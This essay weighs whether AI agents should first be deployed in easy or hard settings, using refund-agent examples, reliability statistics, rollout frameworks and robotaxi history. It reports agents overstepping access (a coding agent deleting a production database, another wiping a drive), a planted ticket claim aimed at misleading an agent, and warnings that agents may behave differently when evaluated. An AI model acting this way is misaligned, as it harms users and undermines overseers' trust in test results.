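# Should autonomous AI agents be first deployed in hard or easy environments?

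## What makes a first setting hard or easy

Developers of an autonomous AI agent have to choose where it will first work with real people. An agent that handles refund requests for an online shop, for example, could start with routine refunds, which the shop's policy settles and the agent will rarely get wrong, or with disputed refunds, which it will often get wrong. The choice determines which customers are affected by the agent's early mistakes and what the shop learns from those mistakes.

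In a routine case, anyone who reads the policy can tell what the agent should do. *LedgerAgent* (2026), which describes a method for keeping customer-service agents to company rules, gives the example of a customer who returns a tablet bought with a gift card and asks for the refund on a credit card. The shop's policy forbids this because it allows refunds only to the original means of payment or to a gift card already on the customer's account. The agent offered the credit-card refund anyway. Agents can fail at routine work, but this mistake is easy to recognize.

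The right outcome is less clear in disputed cases. Amazon's return policy, for example, accepts items in unused condition, but a customer and a shop may reasonably disagree about what "unused" means. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) built 40 return cases around such ambiguities and tested four language models on them, with another model playing the customer. The models reached different outcomes on identical cases, and each was more consistent with itself than with the others. Two people who marked the plausible outcomes for ten of the cases also disagreed substantially. Newer models are more capable than these four, but greater ability cannot remove a disagreement that the policy's wording leaves open.

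Other disputed refunds have a right answer, but the evidence is misleading at first. In a test case from *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026), a customer who has sent back 15 of 30 orders reports receiving the wrong product. This looks like fraud until the agent opens the customer's history and sees that every return was an exchange for another size, which makes approving the refund the correct decision.

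### Agents, settings and first deployment

An AI agent here means an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by acting on software, websites, machines or people, with little human direction. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, uses a broader definition that counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, finds no consensus on a definition but lists common features: some independent planning, deciding and acting over several steps towards a user's goal. How much an agent can do is separate from how much human direction it gets. In an example from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), an agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback can do more, but has less autonomy, than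 one that runs calculations unattended in the background.

A setting is the place where an agent works, along with its users, tasks, tools and conditions. The refund agent's setting changes if a manager stops checking its payments every evening, even if the customers and policy stay the same. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 publicly reported incidents by what broke down between people and the AI system. They concluded that the same model can fail differently on the same task, depending on how much it completes before a person is next involved.

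First deployment means the first use in which the agent's actions have real effects on people outside the development team. Laboratory tests, such as the DRIP-R cases, come earlier. Those cases involved no real customers or money, so a wrong decision lost no money and nobody could gain by cheating. In a supervised trial, which comes between the two, the agent proposes an answer to a real customer's request, and an employee approves or rejects it before any money moves. The employee can stop mistakes before they reach the customer, so a good result depends on both the agent and the employee. For cars, the equivalent of a supervised trial is testing with a safety driver, and the equivalent of first deployment is driverless operation, with no human in the vehicle who could take over.

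Much of the work agents do is supervised. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls (single actions an agent takes through software), Anthropic estimated that 73% had a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. The company suggests this is partly because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

### Five meanings of "hard"

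People call a setting hard when an agent fails there often, when a failure does great harm, when users try to trick the agent, when failures are difficult to notice, or when nobody can undo them. One word covers all five because they often occur together. But a setting can have some without the others, and people arguing about where to release an agent will misunderstand each other if they have different ones in mind.

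Hostile users are only one of several causes of failure. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a support ticket in which a customer has planted a comment claiming that a staff member already agreed to a full refund and a discount. The agent only has to write a short status update without repeating the claim as fact. Tricks like this raise the failure rate, but an agent could just as well fail on the honest shopper's size exchanges.

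Unnoticed failures make a setting look easy, because the agent's record stays clean until someone discovers them. Wang and colleagues found 152 incidents in which an error went undetected before it affected later actions or other people. In one, a coding agent from the company Lovable wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it admitted the people it should have blocked, and more than 170 applications were released with the flaw. Kaffes, in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, an article from Columbia University's engineering school, warns that an agent's mistake may take hours or days to come to light.

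The difficulty of a setting also depends on whether anyone can undo a failure. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report on monitoring agents as they work, rates stakes and reversibility separately. Its examples of high stakes are agents that handle sensitive data or affect people's health, and its examples of irreversibility are agents that make payments, delete data or send messages. A $20 refund to the wrong account would count as irreversible but do little harm. Wang and colleagues describe a much more serious case, in which Google's Antigravity agent, while clearing one project's temporary files, deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Irreversible actions seem to be rare; Anthropic judged that they made up 0.8% of the actions in its sample.

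From here on, a hard setting is one in which the agent fails on a large share of its tasks, and an easy setting one in which it fails on a small share. Neither word says anything about how bad a failure is. The other four meanings get their own names:

- Stakes are the average harm done by one failure, including how far anyone can undo it.
- Irreversible failures are the ones that nobody can undo. They raise the stakes, and sometimes need separate mention.
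- Detection probability is the chance that someone notices and reports a failure.
- Hostile users are a feature of the setting, whatever they do to the failure rate.

IMDA divides risk similarly. It lists task complexity among the factors that make problems more likely, and tolerance for error and the reversibility of actions among those that affect how severe problems are. Access to outside systems appears in both lists, since an agent on the open web encounters more malicious text and can do more damage.

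Hardness in this sense depends on the agent as much as on the setting, so a hard setting may become fairly easy within months as agents improve. Anthropic reports that its coding agent's success rate on the most challenging tasks given to it by Anthropic's own staff doubled between August and December 2025.

### Combining difficulty with stakes

Once failure rate and stakes have separate names, four kinds of setting are possible.

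| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | Agent: sending meeting reminders. Driving: a walking-pace shuttle on a fixed campus loop | Agent: routine maintenance with access to a live customer database. Driving: a dry, quiet motorway at full speed |
| **Hard** | Agent: running an office vending business whose customers haggle. Driving: a cramped car park, where mistakes scrape bumpers | Agent: changing a company's security settings. Driving: turns across fast traffic on a wet night |

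People most readily overlook settings where the work is easy but the stakes are high. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent doing a routine job on a staging system, a copy of a service where engineers test changes. The agent picked up an access token that also gave it control over the live system. In about nine seconds, it deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS, along with the backups on the same storage. Judging the job by its difficulty would not have revealed the risk.

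The vending agent, by contrast, failed often, but the stakes were low. Over three weeks, customers of its office snack business talked it into cutting prices to zero, giving away stock and buying a live fish, until the business went broke.

Ordinary talk about driving also fails to separate how often a car might get into trouble from how bad the trouble would be. In *How AV companies are picking their U.S. launch markets*, Toews called San Francisco a "notoriously difficult driving environment" and praised the flat grid of Las Vegas, but this compared only the likelihood of trouble, not its severity.

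### Target mix and transfer

The refund agent's first setting is seldom its last. The target mix is the mixture of easy and hard tasks that the agent will meet once it is in general use, and it can matter as much as the agent's skill. Suppose that the agent fails on 0.5% of routine requests and 20% of disputed ones. If nine requests in ten are routine, its overall failure rate is

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.45%.

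If only six in ten requests are routine, the same agent fails on 8.3% of all requests. A shop that had tried it only on routine refunds would have seen a 0.5% failure rate and might have expected that rate to continue. People make a version of this error when they compare a vehicle's record in low-risk conditions with averages that include high-risk ones, as Philip Koopman, an engineer who writes about the safety of self-driving cars, notes in a post entitled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*.

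A developer who knows the target mix of tasks can correct for it by reweighting, as in the sum above. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) extends its statistical method to cases where the mix of tasks in the tests differs from the mix in general use. But reweighting can't help with a kind of task that never came up in the tests, and it assumes that a disputed refund is as difficult in the tests as in general use.

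That assumption concerns transfer, the degree to which success or failure in one setting predicts what happens in another. Transfer is high if an agent that misreads dates on routine refunds also misreads them on disputed ones, and low if the disputed cases require something the routine ones never tested, such as weighing a customer's word against a courier's. Practice on easy cases can even do harm. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that keep memories of past work, lists habits that agents may apply to the wrong cases. An agent that has given full refunds for lost parcels may also give them to customers who signed for the delivery, and one that approves small refunds without checking them to save money may do so where that encourages abuse.

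### What a clean record proves

Suppose the refund agent completes *n* tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the outcome of one task does not affect the next, the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for any *n* above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure. For the refund agent, 3,000 tasks without a failure rule out a failure rate above roughly 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, but we can't tell from the record alone.

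After a single failure, a tester needs many more runs to establish the same reliability with the same confidence. *CORE-RL* (2026), which presents a method for certifying the reliability of trained control systems, gives an example with a simulated robot. To show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, a tester needs 45 runs if none fails, 77 if one does and 105 if two do.

The rarer a failure is, the longer the record needed to put a limit on its rate. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The 3/*n* rule gives the same figure. The human rate RAND used for reported injuries is much higher, at 77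 per 100 million miles, so by the same rule a fleet would need only about 4 million miles without an injury to show that its rate was no higher. A fleet can therefore have driven enough to put a useful limit on its injury rate but far too little to do the same for its death rate.

All of this assumes that someone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging evidence about medical harms, tells readers to ask how thoroughly investigators looked, in how many patients and for how long, when a report lists no harms. If people are known to notice only half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles, so 3,000 refunds with no reported failures rule out only failure rates above 1 in 500.

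The rule also assumes a single run of tests whose length is fixed beforehand. A developer who restarts the count after each failure and stops at the first clean run of 3,000 gets many chances to pass by luck. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks has about a 5% chance of a clean run at each attempt, and about a 40% chance of at least one in ten attempts, if the repairs between attempts don't lower its failure rate. Li and colleagues designed their method so that a developer can check the results after every task and stop at any point without invalidating the guarantee. It limits the chance that the next task will reveal a new kind of failure, on the reasoning that developers can fix or plan for the kinds they already know.

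The limit holds only for the setting that produced the record. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for patients of different ages. If 300 of the 3,000 clean refunds were disputed, the limit for disputed refunds is 3/300, or 1 in 100. If none were disputed, the record puts no limit on disputed refunds.

The same test record can support very different conclusions in two settings. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous task, where a clean sheet means that the agent failed at every step. In its example, the task has four steps and the agent fails ten attempts at each. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the start, this record supports 97.5% confidence that its chance of finishing the task is below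 1 in 100 over as many as 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the limit drops to 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent's chance of passing a step is never higher in real use than in the test, an assumption the test does not check.

There are three views on where an agent should start. For an agent that handles a shop's refunds, the easy-first approach is to start with routine requests and add disputed ones later, while the hard-first approach is to start with the disputed ones. The third approach is to choose by stakes, based on how much a wrong refund costs and whether the shop can get the money back. Supporters of the three approaches disagree about how much harm each discovered failure does, whether results transfer from one setting to another, and what can be learned from hard and easy cases.

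## The case for starting in easy settings

A shop that releases its first refund agent is also testing the people and procedures around it. Nobody there has yet relied on the alerts that should catch a wrong payment, reversed a batch of refunds quickly, or answered customers who blame the agent. Supporters of easy-first release want the shop to get these procedures working while the agent seldom fails, before it adds disputed refunds. Drug developers follow a similar order when they begin human trials at low doses, as Waymo did when it began its driverless service in suburban Phoenix. The World Economic Forum (2026) makes the same argument for governments adopting agents, writing that "early wins build the institutional confidence needed to tackle harder problems later."

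### Why begin with easy tasks

While monitoring and repair are still untried, an organisation can cope with a few failures more easily than with many. Suppose the shop's alerts don't work, so it hears of mistakes only when customers complain a week later. At the failure rates used earlier (0.5% for routine refunds and 20% for disputed ones), an agent that handled 1,000 refunds that week would have got about five wrong if they were routine and about 200 if they were disputed. This argument does concern difficulty, because harder tasks produce more failures. But the shop could also limit early failures with a small release, since giving the agent only 25 disputed refunds would also lead to about five failures.

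Operators have to learn to support users, undo the agent's actions and handle incidents. *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a World Economic Forum playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, requires a named person on call for each live agent. It also requires that the organisation be able to pause the agent, withdraw its access and restore the old way of working without delay. The playbook advises building this experience on tasks where errors have small consequences and people can reverse them, before moving to more complex work with a higher impact. This is an argument for low stakes, because operators need a setting where their own mistakes do little harm. A hard setting with low stakes would give them more incidents to practise on.

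Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, is an example of what operators can learn from an easy start. IMDA reports that in October 2025 GovTech gave two coding agents to its own employees only, for use on non-critical systems that held less data, and barred the agents from connecting to outside tools. During this phase it built central logging and had testers attack its safeguards. Among the problems it found were faults in network settings and the strain on employees of approving the agents' constant requests for permission. It fixed these problems before extending the agents to other agencies. The problems came from GovTech's own arrangements, and a harder start would probably have exposed them too, with more going wrong at the same time.

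Early work in easy settings also provides a baseline that makes later faults easier to find. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), written for the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, advises organisations to keep comparing an agent's performance with how it performed at initial deployment. This comparison is useful because failures are hard to trace to their causes. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that a wrong decision at step 7 of a long task may become visible only at step 50.

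A low failure rate makes a new fault easier to notice. Suppose a software update causes ten extra failures per 1,000 refunds. If the shop handles 1,000 routine refunds a week, the weekly count rises from about five to 15, and chance alone would produce a count that high less than once in 4,000 weeks. With 1,000 disputed refunds a week, the count rises from about 200 to 210, and chance alone would produce a count that high more than one week in five. This advantage comes from the tasks being easy, regardless of how much harm each failure does. It lasts only as long as the agent stays the same, however, and Reid and colleagues regard an agent with a reworded prompt or an added tool as effectively a different agent.

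The last argument is that one visible accident could damage public acceptance of a whole programme, including agents that had no part in it. Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, compares this risk to the 1937 crash of the airship Hindenburg. Landymore, in Futurism, quotes him as saying that the airship "was a dead technology from that point on". In The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026), Wooldridge called a similar moment for AI "very plausible", given the commercial pressure to release tools before testing them thoroughly.

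Some experimental evidence suggests that one AI's failure can lower people's opinion of other AIs. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) gave about 1,400 people a story about an assistant at work. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. Readers thought worse of AI systems in general when the assistant was an AI, but their opinion of humans in general did not change when it was a named human. Deliberate sabotage is very different from a mistaken refund, but the paper also describes earlier experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, on wrong decisions about welfare benefits. In those experiments too, people generalised more from one AI's failure to other AIs than from one human's failure to other humans.

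These experiments measured people's opinions after they read a story, and lower opinions would not necessarily lead a government to halt a programme. If the argument holds, it is mainly about how serious and how public a failure would be. Hundreds of small refund errors may attract less attention than one fatal crash, so a developer worried about public permission should first avoid settings where a single failure could be disastrous.

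### What published guidance recommends

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. They recommend evaluating an agent continuously, increasing its access and independence in phases, and reducing both if it fails. They also advise putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature.

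Reid and colleagues describe four stages, written for organisations that run several agents together:

1. Simulations present the agents with simplified problems.
2. Sandboxed tests add realistic constraints but keep the agents isolated from the real world.
3. A pilot puts them to real work on a small scale, with extra safeguards and closer human oversight.
4. Full deployment follows, with monitoring for known failures and ways to discover unknown ones.

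Starting in easy settings is meant to expose failures early, while people can still contain and reverse them. Each stage also tests the assumptions of the previous one. If a pilot's results differ from the simulations, for example, the organisation should find out why before going further.

The checklist by Huo and colleagues covers similar topics in more practical detail. Before release, an organisation should record every step the agent takes, identify the most likely failures in its own field, set measurable conditions for acceptance, and run complete tasks on a copy of the live system. It should also decide which of the agent's decisions need human approval and how to undo the rest. After release, it should watch for warning signs such as repeated failed steps, and match each user's complaint to the record of what the agent did. Huo and colleagues state that failures found on a test copy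 are "orders of magnitude cheaper to fix" than failures in live use, though they cite no measurements for this. Their claim supports thorough testing before any release, whether the first setting is easy or hard.

GitHub's *Safe Rollout* recommends introducing automated workflows in stages. A workflow first only writes reports. It then shows the changes it would make, which is enough if the main doubt is about its judgement. If the changes themselves might go wrong, for instance because two runs could interfere with each other, the workflow makes them on a disposable copy. It changes the live system last. A refund agent, for example, would report on requests, preview its payments, make them in a dummy account and finally send real money.

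Most of this advice limits what an agent can damage. IMDA, for example, suggests controlling who uses the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach during a rollout. None of these controls requires the tasks to be easy, and a shop could complete every step of GitHub's ladder with hard tasks such as disputed refunds. The six agencies come closest to recommending easy work when they describe agents as suited to "repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks", a phrase that combines difficulty with stakes. Overall, the guidance supports starting with low stakes more clearly than starting with easy tasks. It also rests mainly on expert judgement, since it does not compare organisations that started with easy tasks with those that started with hard ones.

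### A staged scheme, step by step

The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) sets the most exact conditions for moving between stages. An agent starts at the lowest of four levels, named after jobs, and has to qualify for each promotion. The alliance, an industry body, later built the scheme into its broader guidance, *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026).

| Level | What the agent may do | Main conditions for promotion |
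|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read data and write reports | At least 2 weeks at this level |
| Junior | Recommend actions, which a person must approve | At least 4 weeks; more than 95% of recommendations accepted; a penetration test, in which testers try to break in |
| Senior | Act within limits and notify people afterwards | At least 8 weeks; more than 99% accuracy; tests with hostile inputs; approval by a risk committee |
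| Principal | Act alone in its own area and refer unusual cases to people | No higher level; any significant incident brings automatic demotion |

Every promotion also requires a record free of critical incidents, a check for security weaknesses, evidence of business value and approval from the agent's technical and business owners.

The alliance places automated refunds, within limits, at the Senior level. A refund agent would therefore spend at least two weeks reading requests and at least four weeks proposing refunds for employees to approve before it could pay customers without prior approval. After eight more weeks, it could qualify to work alone.

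One healthcare IT team adopted the scheme after a near miss with an automated process that had too many permissions. Its agent spent two weeks observing and four weeks recommending fixes, and by the end of the first month people were approving more than 95% of its recommendations unchanged. The alliance reports that the team's work also became faster. This is a single case, reported by the scheme's publisher, and the account ends before the agent acts without approval.

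One weakness of the conditions is that they set a minimum time but no minimum number of tasks. By the 3/*n* rule, eight weeks without a critical incident rule out a rate above about 1 in 1,900 refunds if the agent handles 100 a day, but only a rate above about 1 in 93 if it handles five.

They also don't specify the mix of tasks. With the failure rates above, the refund agent will exceed 99% accuracy as long as disputed refunds make up less than about 2.6% of its work. It could reach the top level by handling mostly routine refunds and then fail on one in five disputed ones. The shop can prevent this by applying the conditions separately to each kind of refund.

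### Too few failures to learn from

An agent that seldom fails gives its developers few failures to study. A thousand routine refunds produce about five failures, and perhaps none of them resemble the mistakes the agent will make on disputed refunds. Operators also need incidents to learn how to handle them.

Supporters of easy-first release reply that developers can provoke failures in tests, where no customer is harmed. Reid and colleagues recommend red teaming, which means deliberately attacking or disturbing a system to find its weaknesses. Testers might give the agent ambiguous instructions, withhold information or make its tools fail intermittently. Reid and colleagues consider this more useful for rare failures than repeating ordinary simulations many times. Under the World Economic Forum's playbook, operators also rehearse alerts, handovers to people and the reversal of the agent's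 actions before release.

The reply is only partly convincing. Red teams find the failures they think to look for, but real customers will do things no tester imagined. The six agencies warn that current evaluations only partially capture real conditions, and that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor to estimate the rate in real use. This corrects for tests that are somewhat optimistic, but a kind of failure that never occurred in the simulation would still have an estimated rate of zero.

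### Pilots that hide faults

In the Gradient Institute's report, Reid and colleagues recommend pilots but warn that people may work more closely with agents in a pilot than in full deployment, and that this can mask coordination problems that appear only when the people step back.

The effect can be large even if the agent's behaviour never changes. Suppose a refund agent makes a wrong proposal in 2.45% of cases and employees catch nine in ten of these. The failure rate for customers is then about 0.25%. If the employees stop checking, it rises tenfold.

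Supervision also changes what the agent encounters. IMDA describes a company, Stability, whose public-facing agent answers questions about the business. Employees read outsiders' messages first and filter out attempts to trick the agent. The company expects to drop this check as the agent becomes safer and more reliable. But a clean record on the messages employees let through is weak evidence of how the agent would respond to the ones they removed.

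Good records solve part of the problem. GitHub advises teams to record what a workflow predicted at the time of each decision, who later corrected it, and whether that person's judgement is reliable. The shop can then count the agent's wrong proposals instead of the wrong payments that reached customers. The share of proposals that employees accept is a weaker measure because tired employees may approve mistakes. The Cloud Security Alliance lists approval fatigue among the risks at its Junior level.

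Saved proposals still don't show how the agent would have handled its own mistakes if nobody had corrected them. If an employee stops a mistaken refund, nobody learns whether the agent would have gone on to cancel the customer's replacement order because of it. Letting the agent run uncorrected on a copy of the system would reveal some of these chains of errors, but not how real customers would react. At some point the shop has to let the agent act without review, and supporters of easy-first release can fairly argue that it should do this where the agent rarely fails, because nobody will catch the failures that remain.

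### Tuning the agent to easy work

A team that spends months on routine refunds will adjust the agent to do well on them. It may shorten the agent's investigations, because routine cases don't need long ones, or reward quick approvals. These changes improve the figures the team watches but may make the agent worse at disputed refunds. The six agencies describe a related danger, in which designers optimise agents for key tests and the agents then adapt their behaviour to particular situations.

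The World Economic Forum's playbook addresses this by treating each expansion of an agent's scope as a new decision that requires new evidence. Success on routine refunds would not by itself allow the agent to handle disputed ones. A team can also set aside some disputed cases at the start, never use them for tuning, and test the agent on them after each major change to see whether it is getting worse at hard work while improving at easy work. This requires preparing hard cases from the beginning, even if no real dispute reaches the agent for months.

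### The cost of delay

Each month that an agent is limited to easy or supervised work, its users may also lose the benefits it would have brought elsewhere. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 refunds a week and saves $3 whenever the agent settles one without an employee. Requiring an employee to approve every refund then costs the shop $3,000 a week. If the agent would fail on 2.45% of refunds and employees catch every failure, approval prevents about 24.5 failures a week, so it is worth the cost only if the average failure would do more than about $122 of harm.

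Many refund errors cost less than that, while one deleted customer database could cost far more. Caution is therefore easiest to justify where stakes are high. The calculation leaves out employees' own mistakes and what the shop learns during the supervised weeks, which may prevent later failures. If the agent would fail less often than the people it replaces, delay prolongs the harm from their mistakes.

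Waiting can also postpone learning. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that "early and frequent contact with reality" helps developers avoid unnoticed errors in their predictions (quoted in Willison, 2023). He was describing gradual improvement through many small releases, so his remark is an argument against a long wait before release and is compatible with starting in easy settings.

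Starting in easy settings need not delay deployment. The World Economic Forum's playbook favours first projects that an organisation can deploy within weeks using its existing systems. If nine in ten refund requests are routine and the rest are disputed, a shop can give the routine ones to an agent immediately and at first go without the agent's help only on the disputed ones. This delay matters more if disputed requests take up most of the employees' time.

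The drawback of starting with easy tasks is greatest where those tasks are hardly worth giving to an agent. The World Economic Forum's playbook recommends agents for work with a clear goal but steps nobody can specify in advance, and ordinary automation for work that follows a fixed script. The six agencies also suggest that organisations consider simpler tools for repetitive tasks, or drop low-value tasks altogether. A shop that already handles routine refunds with a simple program would gain little from giving them to an agent, and might have only disputed refunds left to give it.

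## The case for starting in hard settings

A shop with only disputed refunds left to automate has to start with hard cases. Supporters of hard-first release think other developers should choose to do the same, because they would learn more from an agent that often meets difficult cases. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, made the clearest case for this view. *How Waymo handles autonomous driving in SF* (Crowe, 2021) reports his argument that testing in the hardest places first would let Cruise reach a large scale sooner than starting in easier ones.

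Vogt knew that this was a minority position. In a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Kyle Vogt*), he said the consensus among self-driving car developers was to start in an easier environment, such as a place with mostly sunny weather, and add complex situations over time.

### Cruise's argument for San Francisco

In October 2017, when Cruise's cars still had safety drivers, Vogt published an essay on why the company tested in San Francisco. DeBord, in *GM is testing its autonomous cars*, quotes its central claim: "We believe it's the fastest path toward deploying self-driving cars at scale." Vogt also answered the objection that simpler streets would get cars into service earlier. He wrote that he might have agreed if dense areas were 20% more challenging than suburbs, but that in some cases the increase was 4,658%.

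A 2018 safety report by General Motors, which owned Cruise, gives the counts behind that number. They show how often Cruise's cars encountered six kinds of event per 1,000 miles of autonomous driving.

| Event | Phoenix suburbs | San Francisco | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 919 | 1,462 | 1.6 |
| Lane change | 143 | 772 | 5.4 |
| Construction blocking the lane | 10 | 184 | 19.1 |
| Passing in the opposing lane | 17 | 422 | 24.3 |
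| Steering through construction | 4 | 152 | 39.4 |
| Emergency vehicle | 6 | 270 | 46.6 |

Vogt's 4,658% is the ratio for emergency vehicles, written as a percentage. It is the largest of the six ratios, and left turns were only 1.6 times as frequent in the city. The counts measure how often the cars encountered each situation, not how often they made mistakes, so they are only indirect evidence that the cars would fail more often in San Francisco.

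About five years later, Cruise's *One Million Driverless Miles* (2023) gave the same ratio for a different event, claiming that drivers ran stop signs 46 times more often in San Francisco than in suburban areas. It gave no counts, and the General Motors table has no row for stop signs. The two figures may match by coincidence, but only the one for emergency vehicles has published data behind it.

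By 2023 Cruise was also applying the argument to first deployment. In a report on the safety of its first million driverless miles, Cruise wrote that it had "intentionally" chosen San Francisco because the city was difficult to drive in, and that this had sped up its progress towards operating in other places.

### More events per task

Vogt argues that engineers improve software by working on difficult situations, so they should collect them quickly. Encountering them at a higher rate "gives more examples to work on", he told reporters. "Miles are not created equally," he added, according to Government Technology's *SF Traffic May Actually Benefit Self-Driving Car Testing*. For similar reasons, some drug developers enrol high-risk patients, and some machine-learning researchers pick test cases by difficulty.

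Suppose that one kind of event, such as a refund request from a thief who has taken over a customer's account, comes up once in 10,000 tasks in an easy setting and 46 times as often in a hard one. To meet it 30 times, an agent needs on average

30 ÷ (1/10,000) = 300,000 tasks in the easy setting, but only

30 ÷ (46/10,000) ≈ 6,500 tasks in the hard setting.

At 1,000 tasks a day, that is a difference between ten months and a week.

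The saving is large because the event is rare. Emergency vehicles are much more common, even in suburbs. At the rates in the table, a car meets 30 of them in about 110 miles of San Francisco or 5,000 miles of suburban Phoenix, and a test fleet can cover 5,000 miles within days. But engineers learn most from the encounters that go wrong, and these become rarer as the car improves, so a hard setting then saves more driving. If the car mishandles one emergency vehicle in 100, collecting 30 mistakes takes about 11,000 miles in the city and 500,000 in the suburbs.

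Frequent events are useful only if they resemble what the agent will meet later. In the refund example, if only one in ten of the hard setting's account thefts resembles those elsewhere, the agent needs about 65,000 tasks to meet 30 relevant ones, still far fewer than the 300,000 needed in the easy setting. The hard setting loses its advantage only if fewer than one in 46 are relevant. The advantage disappears sooner when the two settings differ less in how often the event occurs. For example, San Francisco would be a worse place than suburban Phoenix to collect examples of left turns if fewer than about 63% of its turns were relevant elsewhere and all of the suburban ones were.

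It is hard to know in advance how much of what an agent learns in one setting will carry over to another. A 2018 investigation by The Information reported that Cruise was tuning its software to San Francisco, and that much of what the cars had learned there might not carry over to New York, where streets and driving customs differ. Both cities are hard to drive in, so difficulty alone doesn't guarantee that learning will transfer.

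### Faults that force a redesign

Some faults cannot be fixed with small changes. Vogt believed that software designed and tested in the suburbs would need "a complete tear-up" to succeed in dense cities. If he was right, a team that starts in the suburbs could spend years improving a design it will have to discard.

Anne Widera, a former manager at Waymo and at Uber's self-driving unit, told The Information that programming a car with explicit rules works well in suburbs, where it has few objects to predict. In a city, the car may have to predict pedestrians, bicycles, scooters and motorcycles at once. Each moves differently, and predicting all of them precisely may take more computing power than the car can affordably carry. Years of work on suburban rules would not remove that limit.

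A refund agent could have a similar problem. Routine refunds need only the order and the policy, so a team might build an agent that settles every request in one session. A disputed refund may require the agent to ask a courier for evidence, wait three days and then reopen the case. If the agent can't keep a case open, better instructions won't help, so the team has to rebuild the agent.

Waymo's history offers weak support for the argument. The company began its driverless service near Phoenix. Waymo (2022) says it introduced a "new technology stack" (the hardware and software that drives the car) while testing in San Francisco in 2021, but it does not say that the city forced the change.

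The same account suggests a way to find such faults without a hard first deployment. When Waymo already ran a robotaxi service near Phoenix, its cars drove more than 2.7 million autonomous miles in San Francisco with trained specialists at the wheel. A shop could likewise let its agent pay routine refunds on its own but only propose decisions on disputed ones. Supervision can hide chains of errors, but an agent that can't keep a case open will fail even when an employee is watching.

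Cruise began with an easier product. Vogt said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the company first planned to sell kits that would let ordinary cars drive themselves on highways, with a human ready to take over, and to spend the profits on driverless research. It abandoned the kits at the prototype stage after about a year, mainly because investors were willing to back driverless cars directly. Another problem was that Cruise had expected three car models to cover most of the San Francisco market, but a survey of its users suggested that the kits would have to support 20 to 50. A driverless taxi company can choose its own cars, so solving this problem would not have brought Cruise closer to its goal.

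Project managers have a more general version of the argument. In *Tackle the Monkey First*, Astro Teller (2016), the head of X, Google's laboratory for ambitious projects, imagines a team that has to teach a monkey to recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal. He advises the team to spend no time on the pedestal until it knows whether it can train the monkey. He suggests that teams build the pedestal first because they want to show the boss some progress. He praises Foghorn, an X project that made fuel from seawater. The chemistry was fairly straightforward, so the team concentrated on whether the fuel could compete on price, and it ended the project when it could not show that this was achievable within five years.

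Teller's advice applies best when the easy part is worthless alone, as the pedestal is without the monkey. A refund agent that can handle only routine requests is still useful if nine requests in ten are routine. Robotaxis are somewhere in between. The Information reported that demand for rides was lower in suburban Phoenix than in San Francisco, so a company that succeeded only in suburbs would still have had a business, but a smaller one. Foghorn's team also found its answer without exposing the public to any risk. Teller's reasoning supports *attempting* the hardest part early, which a developer can often do in the laboratory.

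### Clean records and false confidence

Hard-first supporters argue that a clean record from an easy setting can be misleading, particularly when investors or regulators compare records from different places. Claims Journal (2018) reported how often engineers had taken over from self-driving cars on California roads during the previous year. Waymo's engineers took over 63 times in 352,000 miles, or 0.18 times per 1,000 miles. General Motors' rate was 0.8, more than four times as high. But General Motors was testing in San Francisco, while Waymo did much of its California testing around suburban Mountain View, so these rates don't show which company's cars would have done better on the same streets.

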